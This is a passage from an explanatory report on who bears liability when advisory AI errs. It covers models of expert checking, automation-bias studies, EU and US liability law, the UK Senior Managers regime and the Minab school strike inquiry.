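- The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, but customers cannot see whether it has.

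For risky options that would be unwise without further information, the rules compare as follows:

| Who is liable | The expert's checking | The developer's investment |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | The right amount | None |
| The developer | Often too little, sometimes too much | Some, though less than ideal |
| The developer, but only if the expert checked | Too much | Some, but only while experts still check |
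| Both, in shares | Better as the expert's share grows | Lower as the expert's share grows |

When the expert is liable, they take the whole harm into account and check the AI's advice whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in improving the system, because customers would not notice the improvement or pay more for it. When the developer is liable, it does invest, but the expert then has less reason to check.

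The values behind one of the paper's graphs suggest how large this effect could be. Put into the model's formulas, they imply that a liable expert would ignore an AI that was reliable less than about 14 per cent of the time, check its favourable advice between 14 and 89 per cent, and follow it unchecked above that. If the developer were liable, the expert would follow favourable advice unchecked at every level. (The values are illustrations rather than measurements.)

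De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be better overall only where it leads to worthwhile checking. Once the basic technology is accurate enough, experts stop checking under either rule. Holding the developer liable then makes more sense because it encourages investment, so the best rule may change as AI improves. For options with low enough risk, making the developer liable is always better.

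In *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, Mao, Huang and Shen (2026) find that as AI becomes more accurate, the best level of liability either falls steadily or rises before it falls, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is.

In the hallucination model, the developer may invest less if experts get better at spotting hallucinations, because it can count on them to catch its errors. If the developer is liable only when the expert checked, experts may check merely to shift liability. A radiologist might similarly leave the images open for a few minutes to create a record. In the model, an expert may even discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway if a court cannot find out what the check revealed and the expert's reputation is hardly at stake.

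The model fits the head scan if we treat sending the patient home as the risky option. But the expert in the model pays for the whole harm, whereas a hospital usually pays the damages for errors by a radiologist it employs. The experts in the model also judge the AI's reliability correctly, which is doubtful in practice because of automation bias.

### Whether accountability improves checking

All these models assume that people who have more to lose check more carefully. The best-known evidence for this comes from simulated flights, in which people rely heavily on automated aids. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who monitored gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events but missed six out of 100. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of those six events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid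 also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges were always right.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used simulated flights to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of it. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), they also verified the aid's recommendations more. But accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested.

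Kupfer and colleagues ran a similar test with AI advice. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick the best five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly with AI, and contained three deliberate errors per post. Some participants received only basic instructions. Others also read that the AI could make mistakes, or that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning.

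People in the responsibility group felt more responsible, scoring 3.5 on a five-point scale against 2.6 for those with basic instructions, but they did not check significantly more. For the first post, they opened an average of 10.5 pages of detailed information, against 8.3 with basic instructions and 15.2 with the warning about errors. No group chose significantly better applicants than the others, perhaps because the task was easy, as every group averaged above four out of five.

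This is close to the missing test of whether feeling responsible makes people check, and the result counts against that idea. The groups were small, though, and people in an experiment may expect to be evaluated regardless of the instructions. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when held accountable for their decision process, but not when held accountable for the outcome. That would favour negligence, which depends on how someone worked, over rules based only on the harm. But it does not explain their own result well, since the responsibility group expected to explain its reasoning.

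Having money at stake seems to protect people from wrong AI advice only in part. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, which the AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost. Among people with access to the AI, these stakes reduced the number of questions on which they consulted it from an average of 5.4 out of six to 4.9, and raised their accuracy from 10 to 17 per cent. People with the same stakes but no AI scored 33 per cent.

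In a later experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it might on a radiologist's screen. The payments raised the share of questions that people with the AI declined to answer from 1 to 7 per cent, while people without it declined 39 per cent. In the checking inequality, *L* was low because the sums were tiny, and *d* was low because participants had little except their memory of the film to check the advice against.

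*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy did not improve raters' overall results, with or without AI help, though it seemed to help on harder examples. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent in studies of experts doing tasks from their own work. It suggests that many other participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly, but the experts' skill could explain the difference equally well.

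*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a preregistered experiment that runs until December 2027, may give a clearer answer. It varies people's accountability for an AI's errors separately from their trust in the AI.

### Negligence and its alternatives

Suppose the radiologist read the scan carefully and the hospital monitored the software, but the radiologist and the software both missed the bleed. The liability rule then determines whether the patient receives any money.

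| Rule | What the patient has to show | Who pays if everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | A careless reading caused the harm | Nobody |
| Product liability | A defect in the software caused the harm | The developer, if there was a defect |
| Strict liability of deployers | A decision made with AI caused the harm | The hospital |
| Vicarious liability for AI | The software did something that would be negligent in an employee | The hospital, if the software's error meets that test |
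| No-fault fund | The scheme covers the injury | The fund |
| Legal personhood | Whatever the law requires for a claim against an AI | The AI's own assets or its insurer |

Courts can apply negligence to new technology without new legislation, because they can ask what reasonable care requires of anyone. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, contrary to much of the legal scholarship. Ramakrishnan argues in part that courts deciding negligence consider the benefits a risky activity brings to others. A court can recognise, for instance, that the head-scan software prevents more harm than it causes.

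The main objection is that the patient gets no compensation if the radiologist was careful, and a radiologist who was careless may become the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues describe.

### Making the developer pay in Europe

Product liability makes the developer answer for a defect even if nobody was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that go on the market or into use from 9 December 2026. Software that a hospital already uses will generally stay under the old rules from 1985.

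The directive explicitly defines software as a product, so the doubt that Lawton and colleagues raised about English law does not arise in the EU. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to a recital cited in DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. A hospital also counts as a manufacturer if it builds software for its own use, puts its name on a product or substantially modifies a product.

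A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient whose bleed was missed could find this hard to prove. If the developer announced that its software misses one bleed in 20, buyers should expect an occasional miss. The patient could answer that courts must consider foreseeable use, and that a tired radiologist trusting the word "clear" is foreseeable. Courts must also consider whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so.

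Several presumptions help the patient. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to provide;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules that protect against this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

A court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices, a design that prevents radiologists from overseeing the software properly might breach a safety rule and so lead a court to presume a defect.

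Under the directive, the developer is also no less liable to the patient when a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. The radiologist's mistake therefore doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, though national law may let the developer recover some of the money from the hospital. No contract can limit what the patient may claim.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might cover some of the unforeseeable errors that worried Matthias, but not a weakness with thin bleeds that the developer had already measured.

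The directive's biggest limitation is that it covers only death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people do not use only for work. A loan applicant whom a bank wrongly rejects on an AI's advice cannot claim, because they have lost only money or an opportunity. Neither can a client who loses a case because a lawyer cited invented decisions.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have covered some of these losses. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 (*Insuring the Fallback*, 2026).

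It would probably not have helped the head-scan patient. A recital excluded harm from a human decision that merely took an AI's advice into account, on the grounds that the victim could trace such harm to a person in the usual way. The drafters thus assumed that advisory AI creates no special difficulty, but the evidence on missed errors and opaque software makes that hard to defend.

### Making the hospital pay

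Under strict liability for deployers, the hospital would pay whenever a decision made with AI harmed a patient, however careful everyone had been. If it bore the whole loss, it would have a reason to find the cheapest effective combination of the measures it controls, such as lightening the rota, showing the AI's verdict later or adding a second reader. The patient would not have to work out which measure had failed.

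But such a rule could discourage hospitals from using software that helps patients. In the invented example, radiologists miss 15 bleeds with the software and 50 without it. Suppose every missed bleed causes the same loss, and the hospital pays for every miss if it uses AI but only for negligent misses if it doesn't. If courts would find negligence in fewer than 15 of the 50, the hospital would pay less if it switched the software off, but radiologists would miss 35 more bleeds. Strict liability for every missed bleed, with or without AI, would remove this incentive, but it would change medical law far more.

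Vicarious liability would treat the software like an employee. If a trainee carelessly told a radiologist that a scan was clear, the hospital would be liable for the trainee's negligence. It seems odd that the hospital could avoid liability by replacing the trainee with a program. Since the hospital is already liable for a negligent radiologist, treating software this way would matter mainly to patients whose radiologist had been careful.

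It is hard to say when a software error counts as negligence. If a court compared the software with a competent radiologist, the hospital would pay for obvious bleeds that the software missed but not for faint ones. If the court compared it with rival products, the court would need to know how they performed on the same scan.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes an approach that avoids this question. Whoever uses an AI agent can be liable for their own negligence in supervising it. This approach would help a patient whose hospital never compared the software's results with later diagnoses, but not one whose hospital had monitored the software properly.

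### Funds and artificial persons

A no-fault fund pays injured people whether or not anyone was to blame. New Zealand has covered most accidental injuries this way since 1974, including many caused by medical treatment, and in return people there can rarely sue for compensation. If the 15 missed bleeds cost patients an average of $40,000 each, a levy of $60 per scan would cover those losses, not counting the cost of running the fund.

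A flat levy would charge a careless hospital no more than a careful one, so it would give hospitals less reason to prevent errors. The fund could charge each hospital according to its record, but chance would distort the figures. A hospital that averages 15 missed bleeds a year could easily have 10 in one year and 20 in the next. A fund for AI injuries alone would also have to decide which injuries the AI had caused.

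The EU's new directive lets member states use or create compensation schemes as a last resort for people who cannot recover their losses because nobody is liable under the directive, or because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. The schemes should preferably not use public money.

Legal personhood would let patients sue the AI itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons". Companies are legal persons even though they have no minds. An AI with compulsory insurance could give patients a single defendant when several firms had built parts of the system.

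But even if an AI were a legal person, its money would still come from its owners, developers or users, who could protect the rest of their assets from the patient's claim by giving the AI too little. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, the tribunal in the Air Canada case called a similar idea "a remarkable submission". Personhood would help even less with advisory AI, because the patient can already identify a radiologist, a hospital and usually a developer.

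### Two American bills

Two bills in the US Senate would move liability in opposite directions. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in June 2025. The bill would protect a developer from civil liability for errors its AI makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the AI's training, testing and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the AI's behaviour, and could leave out only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would have to give professionals clear documentation of the AI's known weaknesses.

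The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new type of failure. It would lose its protection if missing that deadline caused harm. The protection would override claims under state law, except those based on recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office argues that professionals would keep their duty to verify an AI's output under her bill, and that the bill would encourage safer development. The hallucination model offers some support. In it, if customers can see how reliable an AI is, making the expert liable leads both the expert and the developer to behave efficiently. The developer improves its product because experts will pay for reliability.

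Published documents may not show clearly enough how reliable the software is for this to work. They would describe its average performance in tests, which may differ from its performance on a particular hospital's patients and scanners. The bill would also leave some patients worse off, because a patient could recover nothing from either the developer or the radiologist if the developer had disclosed the weakness with thin bleeds and the radiologist had read the scan carefully.

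The definition of a learned professional could also cause disputes, because it requires someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. A patient could argue that a radiologist who merely accepted the system's verdict had not exercised that judgment, and that the developer therefore had no protection. The developer would then have to defend the quality of the radiologist's check.

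Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for harm from defective design or inadequate warnings. Developers could not use contracts to waive this liability. The bill would give the head-scan patient a clearer claim against the developer, but the patient would still have to show that the missed bleed resulted from a defect or an inadequate warning.

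Neither bill has become law. The RISE Act was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

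## Rules on records, explanations and named officers

Under any liability rule, someone must first establish what happened when the decision was made. The radiologist may have made it in two minutes, perhaps a year before the case reaches court, and is unlikely to remember one scan among thousands. The signed report helps little, because very different events could have led to the same wording.

Suppose the patient's lawyer has only a report that finds no bleed. The software may have marked the scan "clear" and the radiologist glanced at the images for nine seconds. Or the radiologist may have studied them for four minutes and missed a bleed that few people would have seen. Perhaps the software flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the flag. Or the developer may have changed the threshold in an update a week earlier, and the previous version would have caught the bleed. The lawyer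 would want to question different people in each case, but can't tell the cases apart without knowing what the software advised, what the radiologist saw, how long they looked and which version was running.

### What a usable record would contain

| Item | Who usually holds it | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The original images | Hospital | Whether a careful reader could have seen the bleed |
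| The software's verdict, and when it appeared on the screen | Hospital, or the developer if the software runs on its servers | Whether the advice was wrong, and whether the radiologist saw it first |
| The software version, threshold and settings | Developer; sometimes the hospital | Whether an update or a setting caused the miss |
| When the radiologist opened the images, and when they signed | Hospital | Whether there was any real check |
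| The queue and the rota for that shift | Hospital managers | Whether there was time for one |
| Test results and complaints from other hospitals | Developer | What the developer knew about thin bleeds |
| The instructions, warnings and training | Developer and hospital | What the radiologist could have known |

An investigator with the old version could rerun the same scan at a lower threshold to see whether the setting explained the miss. With the verdict and the rota, the hospital could also repeat the case with other radiologists.

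Viewing times need more caution. If a scan was open for only nine seconds, that is strong evidence that nobody read all of it, but even four minutes does not prove that the radiologist read it properly, because people can look at a defect without taking it in. Cymek and colleagues suspected that their circuit-board inspectors did this. A log of viewing times also shows how fast each radiologist works, which a manager could use to demand more scans per shift.

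### A duty to explain without the evidence

The hospital has to answer to the patient, but the developer holds much of the information the hospital would need to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article by Piernot and Ana Jankov published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, argues that this mismatch is common. EU law is becoming clearer about which organisation has the legal duty, but that organisation often lacks the technical evidence to reconstruct the decision.

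They explain that several companies usually control the chain of models, data sources, business rules and people behind an AI-assisted decision. Many firms log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but often not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing of the result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

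Piernot and Jankov describe the problem but don't measure how often it occurs. The problem is probably worse for a bank that builds a loan tool on another company's language model than for a hospital with regulated head-scan software, because device makers already have to identify and document their versions. But a hospital that sends its scans to the developer's servers may receive only the word "clear". The hospital could demand version records and access to logs in the purchase contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

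### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires developers to make high-risk systems record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the developer and the deployer monitor the system. The Act specifies minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, which must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

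A comparable list for medical software would cover several rows of the table. Without one, head-scan software could arguably comply with Article 12 by recording only its own events. The radiologist's viewing times are stored in a separate hospital system that Article 12 does not cover.

The logs may also be deleted too soon. Security Boulevard's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) notes that deployers must keep them for at least six months. Developers have the same minimum, and each must keep only the logs it controls. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who made the product. If the patient went home in January 2029 and first heard about the software's role that September, the log could lawfully have been deleted in July. Other laws usually require hospitals to keep the images for much longer,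 so an investigator might be able to see the bleed but not what the software reported about it.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten if somebody died. Before informing the authorities, they may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious harm.

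Somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. When both the software and the radiologist miss something on a scan, the error may come to light only if the patient returns, possibly to another hospital. The developer might also argue that a miss within its stated error rate is not a malfunction. A regulator would then not hear about that miss, or about a cluster of similar ones, unless someone was comparing the software's results with later diagnoses.

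Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right would help a rejected job applicant or borrower even if a person made the final decision, but it applies only to the uses the Act lists. Medical devices are not among them, so the head-scan patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

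Those who do have the right must ask the deployer, which Piernot and Jankov expect to have too little evidence. Logs could supply some of it, but the EU has postponed the logging duty along with other duties.

### Getting evidence from the developer

EU data protection law already lets patients obtain a copy of their medical records, which would include the images and probably the software's finding, but not normally the developer's test results.

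Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a patient who receives a table of error rates by bleed thickness. A developer that refuses to disclose the evidence risks a presumption that its product was defective.

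The patient needs some evidence to obtain more evidence. This may be manageable for a missed bleed, since a second radiologist can point to the bleed on the images and the records may show that the software marked the scan clear. It is harder for someone who only suspects that they got a worse result than other people would have.

The directive's disclosure rule also applies only to the defendant in a product liability claim. The hospital usually isn't the defendant, so the patient would need to use national court procedures to obtain the rota and the viewing times. A developer also cannot disclose what it never recorded, so the rule could reward poor record-keeping. One of the directive's recitals reduces that risk, because it says a product without the logging functions required by law can be presumed defective. This presumption will help patients more once Article 12 applies.

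### Naming an officer in advance

Investigators use records to find the responsible person after harm has occurred. Under the UK's Senior Managers regime, banks, insurers and most other financial firms must identify that person beforehand. The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or by pointing out that everyone had been party to the decision.

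Under the regime, regulators must approve the people in the most senior roles, and each has a written statement of what they are responsible for. A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager under the "duty of responsibility" if it shows that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened;
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

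Parliament had originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began in 2016.

Regulators have already used the regime in a case about a supplier's technology. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the bank had enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines. Abarca's failing resembles a reviewer's because he accepted an assurance without adequately testing it, but he had far more power than a radiologist to demand evidence or delay the launch.

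Applying the regime to AI became a political issue in January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee's main request on accountability asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

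In April the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA rejected criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, saying that existing rules already applied, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026). *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, summarises the FCA's position that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even when a firm outsources the system. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports that the Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned review of AI in retail finance, left the regime unchanged.

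On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in three areas, including governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects. On 24 November the FCA reminded firms that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when it uses AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). If that is true when AI acts alone, it is presumably also true when AI only advises a loan officer.

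The regulators have made it much clearer who answers than what that person must do. A manager responsible for lending could test the scoring system, sample the loan officers' decisions and count how often they catch its errors. It is hard to predict whether a regulator would expect all of this, so the "reasonable steps" standard offers little protection to a manager who can't tell in advance which steps it requires.

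### Another scapegoat, or the right person

One objection is that a named officer could become another moral crumple zone, higher up in the firm. The officer does not train the model and may not understand it, and a supplier may update it without telling them. After a scandal, the firm could dismiss the officer and keep using the system, much as a hospital could discipline a radiologist without changing the rota.

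Defenders of the regime can reply that senior officers control budgets, staffing and deployment, which often decide whether a check works. Medsker and Virmani (2026) support this reply in *The accountability vacuum*, arguing that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous" behaviour hides the role of the people who defined its permissions and authorised its use. They are writing about AI agents, but someone also authorised the head-scan software and decided that two minutes per scan was enough.

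The reply is convincing only if the officer has those powers. NHS standards have long required hospitals in England to appoint a clinical safety officer for health software, a registered clinician who oversees the assessment of its risks. This officer may identify the danger of a two-minute rota but have no money to change it. Naming the executive who sets the budget would fit the principle of control better. That executive could not change the developer's threshold either, but could refuse to buy the software until the developer disclosed it.

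Large firms face a related difficulty because their use of AI spans departments. The regime has no dedicated senior manager role for AI, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard asks what standard would apply to a manager whose involvement is only residual. A firm could name one executive as AI officer, but that person would be answering for other people's choices if the lending department still chose the system and set the loan officers' targets.

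Officers may also protect themselves with paperwork, for instance by commissioning reviews that nobody acts on. Regulators could discourage this by asking how many of the system's errors the reviewers caught and what the officer changed as a result.

### An inquiry without published findings

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent.

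The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and helps people plan strikes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Minab may therefore be a case of wrong AI advice that passed a human check, but the published accounts do not establish this.

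The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next to it, and officers had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own targeting platform to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that planners missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that systems did not exchange information.

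Accounts differ on the AI's role. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) includes over-reliance on AI among the reported causes. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's language model Claude, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting targets. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

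These explanations could all be partly true, but they direct attention to different people:

| Explanation | Whose decisions it calls into question | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | The agency that supplied the data and the officers who used it | The dates of the data and images in the target file |
| Ignored warnings | Whoever dismissed them, and whoever set the pace | A log of the alerts and of who closed them |
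| A note that planners missed | Whoever ran the unconnected systems | The date of the note and the list of people who could open it |
| Over-reliance on AI | The commanders who adopted the system, its developer and the reviewers | Whether Maven proposed this target, and how long anyone spent checking it |

"Humans, not AI" would not settle the matter even if it were right about who made the final decision on the strike. If officers had approved a target that the software proposed from old data, people would have made the decision, but someone would still have to explain the design of the check. If officers chose the target without any AI recommendation, the strike would have little to do with advisory AI.

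In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school in Iran as a target, according to Air Force Times. The findings of an independent investigation went to US Central Command in April. An official told reporters that the delay since then was due to the need to look further, because the failures went back years. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers had again demanded publication.

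Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg story about the report's delay. According to Bloomberg, the report had been almost finished for months, but advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had told staff to hold it until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The EU rules on logs and explanations would not have required it to, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.
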